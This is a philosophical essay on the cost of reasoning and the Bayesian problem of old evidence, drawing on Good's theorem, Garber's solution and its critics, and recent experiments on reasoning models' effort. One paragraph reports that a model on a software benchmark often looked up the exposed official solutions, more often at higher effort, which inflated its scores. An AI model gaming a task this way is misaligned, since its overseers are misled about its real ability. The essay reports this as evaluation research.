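In Hacking's example, guessing is worth 80 cents to a bettor and calculating first is worth $2.40, before counting the effort. These values fit a question with two answers, where a right answer wins $2.40 and a wrong one loses 80 cents. If she gives each answer a credence of 0.5, guessing is worth 0.5 × $2.40 − 0.5 × $0.80 = $0.80, while calculating makes her sure of $2.40. The expected gain from calculating is therefore $1.60, before counting the effort. At 25 cents a step, she should calculate if it takes six steps, which cost $1.50, but guess if it takes seven, which cost $1.75.

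The same stakes show how the limit depends on her initial confidence and on the reliability of her calculation.

| Credence in the likelier answer | Calculation gives the right answer | Value of guessing | Value of calculating, before effort | Most steps worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | always | $0.80 | $2.40 | 6 |
| 0.9 | always | $2.08 | $2.40 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 9 times in 10 | $0.80 | $2.08 | 5 |

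This approach requires no line between obvious and subtle logical truths. Pettigrew has proved de Morgan's laws a hundred times (one of them says that "not (A or B)" is equivalent to "not A and not B"), so he would be irrational to doubt them. A first-year student who doubts them may not be irrational, because deriving them would take her much more effort. The approach also explains why people have no duty to clutter their minds with trivial inferences, which would hardly ever change a decision.

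Good's theorem also has a version for accuracy. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in a claim expects a squared error of 0.25, and a perfectly reliable calculation would reduce it to 0. To decide how much effort that is worth, she has to weigh accuracy against other goods. A person who cares little about accuracy and makes no decisions that depend on logical facts can therefore remain ignorant of them without fault. This conclusion seems right for remote digits of pi.

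Pettigrew holds that beings who reason without effort would have to know all of logic, because for them r is zero. Good's original theorem does not quite establish this, because it requires gathering free information only when the information might change a choice. The accuracy version does establish it, because any discovery that might change a credence improves expected accuracy.

### Deciding whether to think also takes thought

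To apply the rule, the bettor has to estimate how many steps the calculation will take. Making that estimate also takes thought, so she has to decide whether it is worth making, then whether that decision is worth thinking about, and so on. If she had to answer each new question before the previous one, she would never start.

Hacking answered that the bettor can round off the cost at the last level. Estimating the length of the calculation might cost her a few cents, and considering whether to estimate it might cost a fraction of a cent, which she can ignore and act. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, makes a similar simplification. He weighs the quality of a method for assigning credences to unproved statements against the computation it requires, but he assumes that the person comparing the methods can analyse them completely, because modelling that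 person's uncertainty too would create a regress.

Rounding off works only if each level takes less thinking than the one before, and it may not. Estimating how long a proof will take to find can be as hard as finding it. The thinker then has to rely on a habit, such as giving up after an hour. We can judge a habit by its results over many problems.

Designers of reasoning models face the same regress. One common method lets a model stop once it is confident enough of its answer, but *Conformal Thinking* points out that someone still has to set the confidence threshold. That can be harder than choosing a budget of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) made the last level of the regress take very little computation. They trained a small model to use the first token of its response to choose between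 no reasoning, short reasoning and long reasoning. On a standard set of mathematics problems, its average response shrank by 41 per cent, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while its accuracy fell only from 0.796 to 0.782.

Without such training, models are poor at choosing their own level of effort. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick one from a description of the task and found no consistent advantage over choosing at random. Reasoning more about the decision can help, however. The agent in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reasons explicitly about what work to do next. At the main budget settings, it outperformed direct control in every matched comparison across four benchmarks and three frontier models.

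*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to Hacking's problem. Seven models took exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. They were given the points for each question and one limit on reasoning tokens for the whole exam. A good strategy is to start with the questions that offer the most points per token, but the models mostly worked in the printed order, and a question's points had almost no effect on how much reasoning it received. In one set of ten-question exams, 32 per cent of the tokens went to questions that the same model got wrong even when it was given each one alone with up to 40,960 tokens. On 20-question exams, the models would have scored 5 points more on average if they had divided the budget equally among the questions. When the models were told to plan, they spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to the valuable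 questions.

### What extra reasoning buys a model

For users who can set a model's reasoning effort, r has a price in dollars. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, cites developers' figures for two models. Raising the effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. GLM-5.3 solved 31.4 per cent of coding tasks at high effort, using about 50,000 tokens per task, and 34.5 per cent at maximum effort, using about 75,000. Maximum effort therefore used roughly 800,000 extra tokens for each additional task solved. By Pettigrew's rule, it is worthwhile if a solution is worth more to the user than those tokens cost.

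Extra reasoning effort doesn't help on easy tasks. Sun and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks, and on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off can also raise the cost. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls on such tasks, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much.

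A simple rule was more successful. The system tries the lowest effort first and moves to the highest only if an external check rejects the result. For every model and benchmark, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, it raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0 to 88.6 per cent and cut the cost by 17.4 per cent. Part of the advantage comes from a second attempt at failed tasks, and the check also provides information that the model's reasoning does not.

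Models do not always use extra effort for reasoning. On a software benchmark that exposed the official solutions in the project's history, GPT-5.6-sol looked at the solution in 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 per cent at its highest tested setting. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the higher setting dropped from 77.3 to 59.1 per cent. Some of the apparent benefit of longer thinking therefore came from looking up solutions.

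As with factual questions, the benefit depends on whether the model already has the information it needs. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models judge other models' answers, and compared verdicts given within 10 tokens with verdicts given after up to 8,192. On a test about what a pronoun refers to, the longer budget raised the accuracy of one judge, Qwen3-4B, from 71.4 to 94.6 per cent. But on the visual test in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), spending nearly a hundred times as much on GPT-5.5 raised its accuracy only from 2.4 to 10.6 per cent, and spending 31 times as much on Fable 5 did not improve its accuracy at all. The models failed to pick out the right evidence in the images, and more reasoning did not make up for that.

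Accuracy fell with more thinking in other experiments. Another judge in *SLMJury*, Qwen2.5-3B, fell from 96.0 to 85.5 per cent on a set of mathematics solutions because it followed plausible but mistaken steps in the work it was judging. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B was given one worked example and scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on computer-use tasks at low and high effort. High effort helped five and made no significant difference to four, but Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped from 13.5 to 3.0 per cent because repetitive reasoning used up its limit of 20 steps.

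### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to find tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. In their controlled set-up, they told the model how much to reason. In their natural set-up, they let it decide, took five responses to each question and compared the shortest with the longest.

In their simplest task, the model reads that it has, for example, an apple and an orange, followed by up to five irrelevant mathematical statements, and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time, but with longer reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent in both set-ups. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent in the natural set-up, while OpenAI's o3 was steadier.

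A second task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Including a few students with known grades in the prompt largely solved the problem.

Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to produce a decline, so their results show that it can happen but not how often. The same models kept high accuracy on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks. Length can also be a symptom of difficulty. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6's median failed attempt used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as its median successful one, as one would expect if hard problems take longer and fail more often. The natural set-up removes differences between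 questions by comparing responses to the same question, but a response may still be long because it went wrong early. The declines in the controlled set-up are therefore better evidence that the extra reasoning itself does harm.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut each chain of thought at many points and made the model answer from each point. They tested six models, generating 16 chains for every question and 16 answers at every cut. On average, 64.3 per cent of the reasoning tokens came after the point of highest accuracy, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 percentage points below that peak.

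These figures probably overstate the harm, because the peak is the highest of many noisy measurements. Suppose a model has a constant 50 per cent chance of answering correctly at each of 32 cuts in a chain. With 16 answers at each cut, the highest measured accuracy will average about 75 per cent, so accuracy will appear to drop by 25 points although nothing has changed. The evidence is stronger that most of the later steps left accuracy the same, so they wasted tokens but did not cause errors.

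### Where Good's assumptions fail

Good's theorem is about what a thinker can expect before an inquiry begins, so it allows individual inquiries to end badly. A chain of thought that passes through the right answer and ends with a wrong one does not contradict it. An average decline like the one on the fruit question is harder to reconcile with the theorem and suggests that the models do not satisfy its assumptions.

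The most important assumption is that the thinker updates correctly on what she finds. Suppose a misleading presentation makes the bettor's calculation come out right only four times in ten, and she trusts it anyway. Calculating is then worth 0.4 × $2.40 − 0.6 × $0.80 = $0.48, less than the 80 cents she would get by guessing, even if every step is free. If she knew how unreliable the calculation was, she would bet on the opposite answer and expect $1.12, so the information has value and she loses only by misusing it. A correct updater would also ignore an irrelevant statement about probability, however long she thought, because it has a likelihood ratio of 1 for any claim about the number of fruits. The theorem does not apply to a thinker who reads each new step as support for the answer it already favours.

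Good also assumed that gathering information does not affect how well the available acts turn out. This assumption failed for Gemini 3.5 Flash when its reasoning used up the steps it needed for acting. It can also fail for a person who calculates until the betting closes. In principle r can include such losses, but a price per token leaves them out.

Finally, the theorem concerns what the thinker herself expects. A model that is too confident in its long derivations overestimates the gain from more reasoning, so it can follow Pettigrew's rule exactly and still reason for too long. Someone who has measured the model's accuracy on similar tasks at several reasoning lengths can set a better budget than the model can. Gema and colleagues recommend testing models this way, across the full range of reasoning lengths.

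## Learning that a theory entails a known fact

A person can use Good's theorem to decide whether a calculation is worth the effort, but not to work out how much its result should change her confidence in a scientific theory. Garber traced Einstein's new confidence to the discovery that general relativity entails the anomaly, and set out to show that a Bayesian can treat such a discovery as ordinary learning.

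He agreed with Glymour that old evidence sometimes adds nothing. If someone builds a hypothesis to account for old evidence e, and knows from the start that it does, her initial credence in the hypothesis already reflects the fit. Glymour's result is puzzling only when she forms the hypothesis without e in mind and later discovers that it accounts for e.

### Two ways to update on a proof

Garber compared two models of what a person should do when she learns that h entails e. On the conditionalization model, she treats "h entails e" like any other piece of evidence:

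new P(h) = old P(h | h entails e)

In the evolving probability model, which he found in scattered remarks by I. J. Good, she raises P(e | h) to 1 and adjusts her other credences until they are coherent again. Coherence is then a goal that she may not have reached at any given moment.

One of Garber's three objections to evolving probability is that it doesn't determine what the new credences should be. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in h and 0.3 in "h and e", and then proves that h entails e. The two credences must now be equal, and she can make them so by lowering the first to 0.3, raising the second to 0.4, or raising both to 0.5. The same proof could therefore lower her credence in h, leave it unchanged or raise it. Garber also objected that the model has one rule for logic and another for observation, which preserves the asymmetry he found absurd.

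His most serious objection was that evolving probability changes nothing in the case of Mercury. Einstein was already certain of e, so his P(e | h) was 1 and needed no adjustment.

### A language with three sentences

The conditionalization model works only if a person can have a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in "h entails e". The betting argument seems to rule this out. Hacking had avoided the problem by tying the axioms to what a person knows. Garber thought Hacking's approach would sacrifice too much of the mathematics, so he kept the axioms at full strength and applied them to a smaller language.

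Garber distinguished two pictures of what Bayesian theory is for. On the global picture, it describes a scientific robot whose language can express every hypothesis, every observation and all of mathematics. The possible states of the world are the complete, consistent descriptions in that language, and coherence requires logical omniscience. He doubted that any such language exists. On his local picture, the theory is more like a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter to the problem.

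For Mercury, three sentences are enough: h, e and "h entails e". The calculator treats each as an unanalysed unit, although the scientist still knows what they mean and uses that knowledge to choose her initial credences. All eight ways of assigning true or false to the three sentences count as possible. Coherence now requires certainty only about sentences that are true in all eight, such as "h or not h".

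So far, nothing connects "h entails e" with entailment. Garber therefore added a constraint, called (K*), which represents the rule of modus ponens:

P(h and e and "h entails e") = P(h and "h entails e")

(K*) assigns zero credence to a state in which h is true, "h entails e" is true and e is false. On Pettigrew's later account, a person has to exclude this state directly to learn what "entails" means. Under (K*), if an agent is certain that h entails e, her credence in h approaches 0 as her credence in e does. (K*) does not fully define entailment, since reading "h entails e" as "h and e are both true" would also satisfy it. Garber considered adding further constraints, but each one would bring the agent closer to omniscience.

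He then had to show that (K*) does not reintroduce omniscience. He considered an infinite list of basic sentences, together with every sentence of the form "A entails B", where A and B are combinations of the basic ones. His theorem T2 is that some coherent set of credences satisfies (K*) and gives each of these entailment sentences a value strictly between 0 and 1, except those in which A is a tautology (true in every row of its truth table) and B is a contradiction.

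T2 does not cover the Mercury case, because the credences constructed in its proof make only tautologies certain. Theorem T3 covers evidence that is already certain. For any credences in h and in "h entails e" that are strictly between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many coherent sets of credences that include those two values, satisfy (K*), make e certain, and make h more probable given that it entails e. The theorem assumes that e is not a contradiction and that truth tables alone do not show that e entails h or rules it out.

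The agent still has to know every tautology in the small language. With three sentences, that means checking eight rows of a truth table. The number of rows doubles with each added sentence, so the requirement is realistic only for small problems.

### How far the credence moves

Garber illustrated T3 with a person who is certain of e and has a credence of 0.4 in h and 0.4 in "h entails e".

| | h entails e | h does not entail e | Total |
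|---|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

If she learns that h entails e, only the left column remains, and her credence in h rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. If she learns that it doesn't, only the middle column remains, and her credence falls to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. Before she does the calculation, she gives the first result a credence of 0.4 and the second 0.6. Her expected credence in h afterwards is therefore 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × (0.1 / 0.6) = 0.4, the same as now. She cannot expect the calculation to raise her credence in h on average, and if learning that h entails e would raise it, learning that it doesn't has to lower it.

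Garber derived the table from one in which h and "h entails e" are independent, with cells of 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.36. He added 0.14 to the two cells where both sentences are true or both are false, and subtracted 0.14 from the other two. Without this change, learning the entailment would have left the probability of h at 0.4. A shift of 0.10 in the opposite direction would have lowered it to 0.06 / 0.4 = 0.15. All these tables are coherent and satisfy (K*), so the theorem shows only that learning the entailment can raise the probability of h.

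Her credence in h rises exactly when she thinks h is more likely to entail e if h is true than if it is false. In the table, those probabilities are 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.17. Their ratio is 4.5, which turns odds of 2 to 3 on h into odds of 3 to 1. Garber did not expect this condition to hold when h is an arbitrary hypothesis in biology and e is Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, in the same volume, gives an example in which an entailment counts against a theory. If a theory of acupuncture turned out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, the most likely explanation would be that the theory is inconsistent and therefore implies everything.

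Einstein's 1913 work with Besso comes close to being a case where the derivation fails, since the *Entwurf* theory yielded only 18 of the missing seconds. If deriving the full amount would have made him more confident in the theory, failing to derive it should have made him less confident. It is hard to tell whether it did, because he kept quiet about the result. Weinstein thinks he probably hoped that further terms would make up the shortfall, in which case he had not yet ruled out the entailment. The failure also gave no advantage to the main rival, Gunnar Nordström's theory of gravitation. Besso applied the same method to that theory in 1914 and found that it could not account for Mercury either.

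### Conditions that guarantee a rise

Garber said he could find no illuminating description of when learning an entailment should always raise credence in h. Jeffrey tried to supply one, with help from David Lewis, John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore. He started with Isaac Newton's use of universal gravitation to explain the tides. Jeffrey supposed that Newton, before he knew the truth about the tides in detail, expected his theory to imply it.

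If someone is sure that a theory makes a definite prediction about the tides, finding that the prediction is correct ought to encourage her. A true theory cannot have a false consequence, but a false theory can. Applied to a known fact e, the argument has three cases: h entails e (call this R, for right), h entails that e is false (W, for wrong), or h entails neither. Someone who is certain of e gives no credence to h and W together. Jeffrey's condition is that learning that h makes some prediction about e, right or wrong, would not lower her credence in h:

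P(h | R or W) ≥ P(h)

The rest of the proof is short. All of the credence in h that lies within "R or W" lies within R, so

P(h | R) = P(h | R or W) × P(R or W) / P(R)

If her credence in W is above zero, the last fraction is greater than 1, so P(h | R) is greater than P(h). For example, if her credences are 0.4 in R, 0.2 in W and 0.4 in h, her credence in h rises to at least 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.6.

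John Earman pointed out in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) that if R and W are equally probable, the fraction is 2, so learning R at least doubles the credence in h. Jeffrey's condition therefore cannot hold for any theory whose credence starts above 0.5. *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (Sprenger 2015) adds that precise predictions make a theory worth investigating but do not make it more likely to be true. As Karl Popper argued, a theory with more content has more ways to be wrong. These points show that Jeffrey's condition is not a general rule of rational belief. His result does not require it to be one, because he stated it only for people whose confidence in h would not fall if they learned that h makes some prediction.

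Earman proposed replacing Jeffrey's condition with an ordinal one, which requires only that h be more probable if it entails e than if it entails neither e nor not-e. This is enough for learning that h entails e to raise the credence in h. P(h) is an average of the credences in h in the three cases, and the credence in case W, where h entails not-e, is 0. If P(h | R) is higher than the credence in the "neither" case, it is therefore higher than the average. Sprenger objects that this condition nearly assumes what it is meant to prove. Earman also considered assuming that the scientist is certain from the start that h entails either e or not-e, but he rejected that because it doesn't fit the history. Even Einstein's published paper on Mercury gave an incomplete derivation, since he had no proof that his solution of the field equations was the only one.

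### Explanation and the rival theories

Many scientific explanations are not deductions, and a theory's success usually matters more when its rivals have failed. Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, allowed for both points. They replaced "h entails e" with "h adequately explains e" and added a second sentence, that h's best competitor adequately explains e. This gives four cases, and a person has a credence in h for each:

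| Which theory explains e | Credence in h | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only h | a | 0.7 |
| Both h and its rival | b | 0.4 |
| Neither | c | 0.4 |
| Only the rival | d | 0.1 |

Their four conditions are a > c, a > d, b > d and b ≥ c. The credence in h given that h explains e is a weighted average of a and b, and the credence in h given that it does not is a weighted average of c and d. Both a and b are higher than both c and d, except that b may equal c. So if all four cases have some probability, the first average is higher than the second. If the four cases in the example are equally probable, the credence in h starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.55 when the person learns that h explains e.

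Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, found that these conditions leave open whether a is higher than b. If the values are 0.4, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, in the order of the table, all four conditions hold. But if the cases are equally probable, learning that h alone explains e then lowers the credence in h from 0.45 to 0.4. They fix this by requiring b and c to be equal, which makes a the highest of the four.

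Eva and Hartmann also suggest a simpler account, based on the claim that h is the only available theory that adequately explains e. In 1915, the alternative explanations of Mercury's orbit included an unseen planet called Vulcan and a ring of matter around the Sun, but neither was then a serious competitor. The account assumes only that h is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, so any increase in confidence in the claim raises the credence in h. But this assumption is equivalent to saying that learning the claim would raise the credence in h. Eva and Hartmann reject Earman's ordinal condition for being too close to its conclusion, and their own assumption is at least as close, though it fits the history better.

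### Does this work for explanations that are not deductions?

Sprenger took a different route, which uses two kinds of credence. He imagined a scientist who understands the theories involved but is an imperfect logician and does not know everything that has been observed. This scientist's credence in e can be below 1 even though e is in fact well known. The idea comes from Colin Howson, who later rejected solutions in Garber's style altogether. Sprenger set three conditions on these imagined credences:

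1. If h is true and entails e, then e is certain.
2. If h is false, learning whether h entails e does not change the probability of e, which is above 0.
3. If h is true but does not entail e, the probability of e is below a certain limit. The limit is the odds that h entails e if h is true, divided by the odds that it does so if h is false.

He defends the second condition with the example of Steven, who has had to cancel a ski trip. If Steven says he would have bought a winter jacket for the trip, that gives us no reason to change how likely we think he is to buy one. The third condition is weaker than it looks, because if the truth of h has no bearing on whether h entails e, the limit is 1 and e only has to be less than certain.

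Suppose h and "h entails e" are independent and each have a credence of 0.4. Suppose also that e is certain if both are true and has a probability of 0.5 otherwise. Given e alone, the credence in h is 0.28 / 0.58, or about 0.48. Given both e and the entailment, it is 0.16 / 0.28, or about 0.57. Sprenger proved that learning the entailment always raises the credence in h when the three conditions hold. If someone designed h to fit e, the entailment is already certain given e, so learning it does not raise the credence in h. A second version of the theorem covers cases where h explains e without making it certain.

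Eva and Hartmann reply that scientists who know the same principles often disagree about how probable the data are, so the imagined scientist has no definite credences. They also question the third condition. A person can be nearly certain of e for reasons unrelated to h, and the condition then fails if a true h is somewhat less likely than a false one to entail e.

In *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, Kinney (2017) accepts Garber's solution for deductions for the sake of argument, but thinks that extending it to other explanations fails. In his example, doctors wonder whether a patient with lung cancer smokes. If they already know how common smoking is among people with lung cancer, that frequency fixes their credence that the patient smokes, and learning that smoking explains the disease doesn't change it. If they have only just learned the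 frequency, it is new evidence, so the problem of old evidence doesn't arise.

The remaining cases have no frequencies. Suppose two materials are stored together only once, the warehouse burns down, and a later chemical theory implies that the combination probably causes fires. Hartmann and Fitelson's first inequality holds here only if the theory is more likely to explain the fire if it is true than if it is false. Kinney rejects the defence that a true theory of such events should explain them, because there have been no other such events. He therefore concludes that the inequalities are either false or lack support. Against Sprenger, he argues that a false theory can explain as well as a true one. For example, economists use Harold Hotelling's model to explain why similar shops cluster together, although it assumes that people move along a line.

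Kinney's argument about frequencies seems right when the doctors have already worked them out. But they may have thousands of patient records in which nobody has counted the smokers. Counting them would be a calculation on old data, and the result would be a mathematical fact, as in Garber's original case.

The warehouse example is less of a problem for Sprenger than for Hartmann and Fitelson. A chemist might have to calculate whether the theory makes a fire probable. Someone who accepts the theory should expect a fire more if the calculated probability is high than if it is low, even without a record of earlier fires. This also doesn't require true theories to explain more than false ones. In the numerical example above, h and the entailment start out independent, but once e is taken into account, the entailment has a probability of 0.57 if h is true and 0.40 if h is false. Kinney found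 no justification for this kind of difference. However, accepting it means accepting Sprenger's imagined credences, which remain hard to specify.

### When a model reports that a theory explains the data

Suppose a reasoning model is given a theory h and some published data e, and after a long chain of thought it writes that h explains e. On Garber's account, this can raise the model's credence in h only if the model was unsure beforehand whether h entails e. If the model built h by adjusting it until it fitted e, the fit was never in doubt and doesn't raise its credence in h. One way to check whether the model was unsure is to ask it, before it starts the derivation, how likely it thinks it is to succeed.

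Failing to find a derivation must also count against h, though less strongly than a proof that none exists. If the model in Garber's table finds 80 per cent of the derivations that exist and never accepts a false one, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability of h from 0.4 to 0.16 / 0.68, or about 0.24. A proof that h does not entail e would lower it to 0.17. The better the model is at finding derivations, the more an unsuccessful search should lower its credence in h.

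A model's report that a theory explains the data is weak evidence for the theory if the model can make almost any theory appear to fit almost any data. If it reports an explanation for 90 per cent of true theories and 80 per cent of false ones, the likelihood ratio is only 1.125. A report of success then raises h from 0.4 to 0.43, while a report of failure lowers it to 0.25. Researchers could estimate these rates by giving the model theories already known to be true or false, together with the relevant data, and counting how often it reports an explanation for each kind.

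## Whether the deduction or the data does the confirming

If Einstein became more confident of general relativity because he learned that it entails the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, then the entailment, not the orbit, seems to have supported the theory. Garber accepted this, but Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, thinks it is a mistake and argues that ordinary Bayesian theory can explain how the orbit itself confirmed relativity. The dispute matters to anyone who finishes a long calculation, because they need to know whether they have gained new evidence or only learned how strong their old evidence was.

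### Howson's case against Garber

Howson complains that Garber's agent suffers from "selective blindness", because she must be certain of every tautology in her small language but may doubt the unanalysed sentence "h entails e". Suppose h is really "A and B", and e is A. If the language also contains C and D, she must be certain that if C and D are both true, C is true. Yet she may doubt that h entails e, which holds for the same reason. Howson credits the point to Eells (*Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, 1990), who adds that Garber also asks too much of the agent. She must recognise enormously long tautologies, but she may doubt that everything red is red, because no truth table shows it.

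The criticism is fair where an entailment is easy to see. But no physicist could see at a glance that relativity implies an advance of 43 arcseconds, so doubt was reasonable until Einstein had done the calculation. Eells thought that whether a rational person must recognise something should depend on how complex it is, and he left it to others to say how complexity should be measured. Skipper and Bjerring's count of inference steps is one possible measure.

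Howson's next premise comes from Kurt Gödel, who showed how to assign a number to every sentence and every proof. "h entails e" then becomes the arithmetical claim that some number codes a proof of e from h. On Garber's account, a truth of arithmetic therefore confirms a theory of gravity, which Howson finds bizarre. It would be bizarre if the arithmetic did this alone, but it raises confidence only for someone who also has the observation. If nobody had yet measured Mercury's orbit, the same calculation would have given Einstein a prediction to test but no reason to be more confident in his theory.

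Howson also appeals to the judgement of physicists. In his 1915 paper, Einstein called Mercury's motion an important confirmation of his theory, and physicists have generally ranked it above the other two early tests, the bending of light by the Sun and the gravitational red shift. Howson thinks a theory of confirmation should reproduce such a unanimous judgement or give a convincing reason why the experts were wrong. Fleisher (2021), in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, repeats a related point from John Earman. Physics students usually hear that relativity explains Mercury's orbit before they learn any details of the theory. They already know about the entailment when they study the theory, but the orbit is still good evidence for them. This is a serious problem for the view that only the discovery of an entailment can confirm a theory in such cases.

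Finally, Howson thinks Garber confused the cause of a belief with the support for it. Einstein's calculation almost certainly made him more confident of relativity, but a drug could have done the same, and nobody would call the drug evidence. Howson is right that causing a belief is not the same as supporting it. But the calculation also made Einstein's new confidence reasonable, which a drug would not have done, and Howson's own solution has to account for that difference.

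### The calculation without Garber's extra sentence

Howson's solution, which he takes from Roger Rosenkrantz, uses objective Bayesianism, an older form of Bayesian theory. It treats a probability as a relation between a claim and a stated body of information, rather than as one person's credence, much as entailment is a relation between a conclusion and its premises. The physicist Edwin Jaynes imagined a robot that works out such probabilities by fixed rules.

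The robot starts with the physics of 1915, leaving out the anomaly. Relativity predicts an advance of 43 seconds per century, and the observed figure was 45, give or take 5. The robot can therefore give the observation a probability of 1 if relativity is true. Newtonian theory with the known planets predicts no unexplained advance. The observed figure differs from that prediction by nine times the margin of error, so the observation is very improbable if Newtonian theory is true. If that probability were one in a million, the anomaly would turn odds of 1,000 to 1 against relativity into odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour.

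A high likelihood ratio isn't enough by itself to make a hypothesis credible. In an example adapted from Howson, a fair-looking coin lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses, and someone proposes that the coin was bound to land heads exactly 50 times and that most of the moon is made of green cheese. This hypothesis makes the result certain, whereas a fair coin has only about a 0.08 probability of producing it, so the likelihood ratio favours the hypothesis by more than 12 to 1. Only its negligible starting probability keeps it from being taken seriously. Howson argues that relativity had a much higher starting probability because it was simple, rested on a few unifying principles and needed no special assumption to account for Mercury's orbit. He doesn't give an exact figure, but the likelihood ratio is so large that he doesn't need one.

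The argument depends on giving the anomaly a probability below 1. The robot can do this because its stated information omits the anomaly. A person who knows about the anomaly cannot, if her probabilities are meant to be her actual credences. *The 'old evidence' problem* (Howson, 1991) proposed using the credences she would have had without that knowledge. By 2017 Howson thought this was incoherent, since the subjective theory requires credences to reflect what the person actually believes.

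Others had found it hard to say what credences a person would have if she had not learned the evidence, e. Bas van Fraassen's 1988 paper *The Problem of Old Evidence* points out that astronomers could have missed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit only if nineteenth-century science had developed very differently, and nobody knows whether scientists would then have understood Einstein. Eells notes that learning e might have saved the person's life, in which case she would have had no credences without it.

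The robot needs no alternative history, but it still needs a version of 1915 physics without the anomaly. Deleting the figure of 45 seconds is not enough, because the remaining information would include Leverrier's calculations and the planet Vulcan, which he proposed to explain them. Fleisher points out that, in general, removing R from a body of knowledge that contains P and "if P then R" means giving up at least one of those two, and logic does not determine which. The choice hardly matters for Mercury, because the likelihood ratio is enormous on any reasonable version, but it could matter a great deal if the ratio were 3. Howson accepts that the answer is partly indeterminate in such cases.

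Howson's account has a more important gap. He describes how the robot might reason when someone tells it that relativity entails the anomaly, but a robot that obeys the standard axioms is logically omniscient and would not need to be told. Howson's calculation explains why the orbit supports relativity, but not why Einstein was right to become more confident only after doing his own calculation.

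### Why the change of mind still needs explaining

Some of Garber's critics concede this. Van Fraassen rejects Garber's solution but agrees that Bayesians must explain why a person's opinion of a theory improves when she realises that it fits old evidence. Howson says that Bayesians urgently need a theory of probability for mathematics, because mathematicians discuss how probable the Riemann hypothesis is, given the many cases that agree with it. A logically omniscient robot would have been certain of that hypothesis all along, but according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), people had to wait until November 2026, when AI systems helped to produce a machine-checked proof.

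Van Fraassen objects that Garber's new sentence may not mean "h entails e". Garber required only that it obey modus ponens, and many other sentences do that. A stubborn Bayesian could attach the same label to whatever unknown fact Einstein had learned, and prove Garber's theorems about it more easily. Van Fraassen therefore adds a version of the logical rule of conditional proof. If none of the credences the agent might come to have gives any weight to h being true and e false, she must be certain that h entails e.

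This rule ruins Garber's solution if "might come to have" means "could reach by conditionalizing". The proof compares "h entails e" with the much weaker claim that either h is false or e is true.

1. By modus ponens, "h entails e" can be true only if the weaker claim is, so it cannot be more probable.
2. Suppose the agent learns the weaker claim. Conditionalizing never revives a possibility with probability 0, so none of her later credences can give weight to h without e. The rule then makes her certain that h entails e.
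3. The stronger claim is therefore certain given the weaker one, and the two must be equally probable.

Einstein already knew e, so he was already certain of the weaker claim. He would have had to be certain of the entailment too, which would have left him nothing to discover. Garber could avoid this by including credences in which e is uncertain, but then he needs the same imaginary credences as his rivals.

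But the added rule seems too strong. Under it, anyone certain that Paris is in France would also be certain that every sentence entails that Paris is in France. A better rule would count only the possibilities that a person has ruled out by reasoning, not those she has ruled out by observation. To apply this rule, she has to remember why she believes e, which is easier than imagining a life in which she never learned e. Van Fraassen is still right that modus ponens alone does not make Garber's sentence mean entailment.

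Eells is more sympathetic to Garber. He shows that the problem of old evidence is several problems, which differ in whether the theory or the evidence came first, whether someone designed the theory to explain the evidence, and when someone asks if the evidence confirms the theory.

| Which came first | When she asks | Did someone design h to explain e? | Eells's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theory | After learning e | Not relevant | e raised her credence when she learned it, and remains evidence for that reason |
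| The evidence | When h is new | Yes | e does not confirm h |
| The evidence | When h is new | No | Discovering how h and e are related confirms h |
| The evidence | Long afterwards | Yes | e is still not evidence for h |
| The evidence | Long afterwards | No | The earlier discovery remains part of her evidence |

Einstein's case is in the third row, and a present-day physicist's is in the last. Eells distinguishes confirmation, a one-time event, from being evidence, a lasting status. The orbit cannot raise a physicist's confidence every time she thinks of it, but it can remain part of her evidence because it once raised her confidence.

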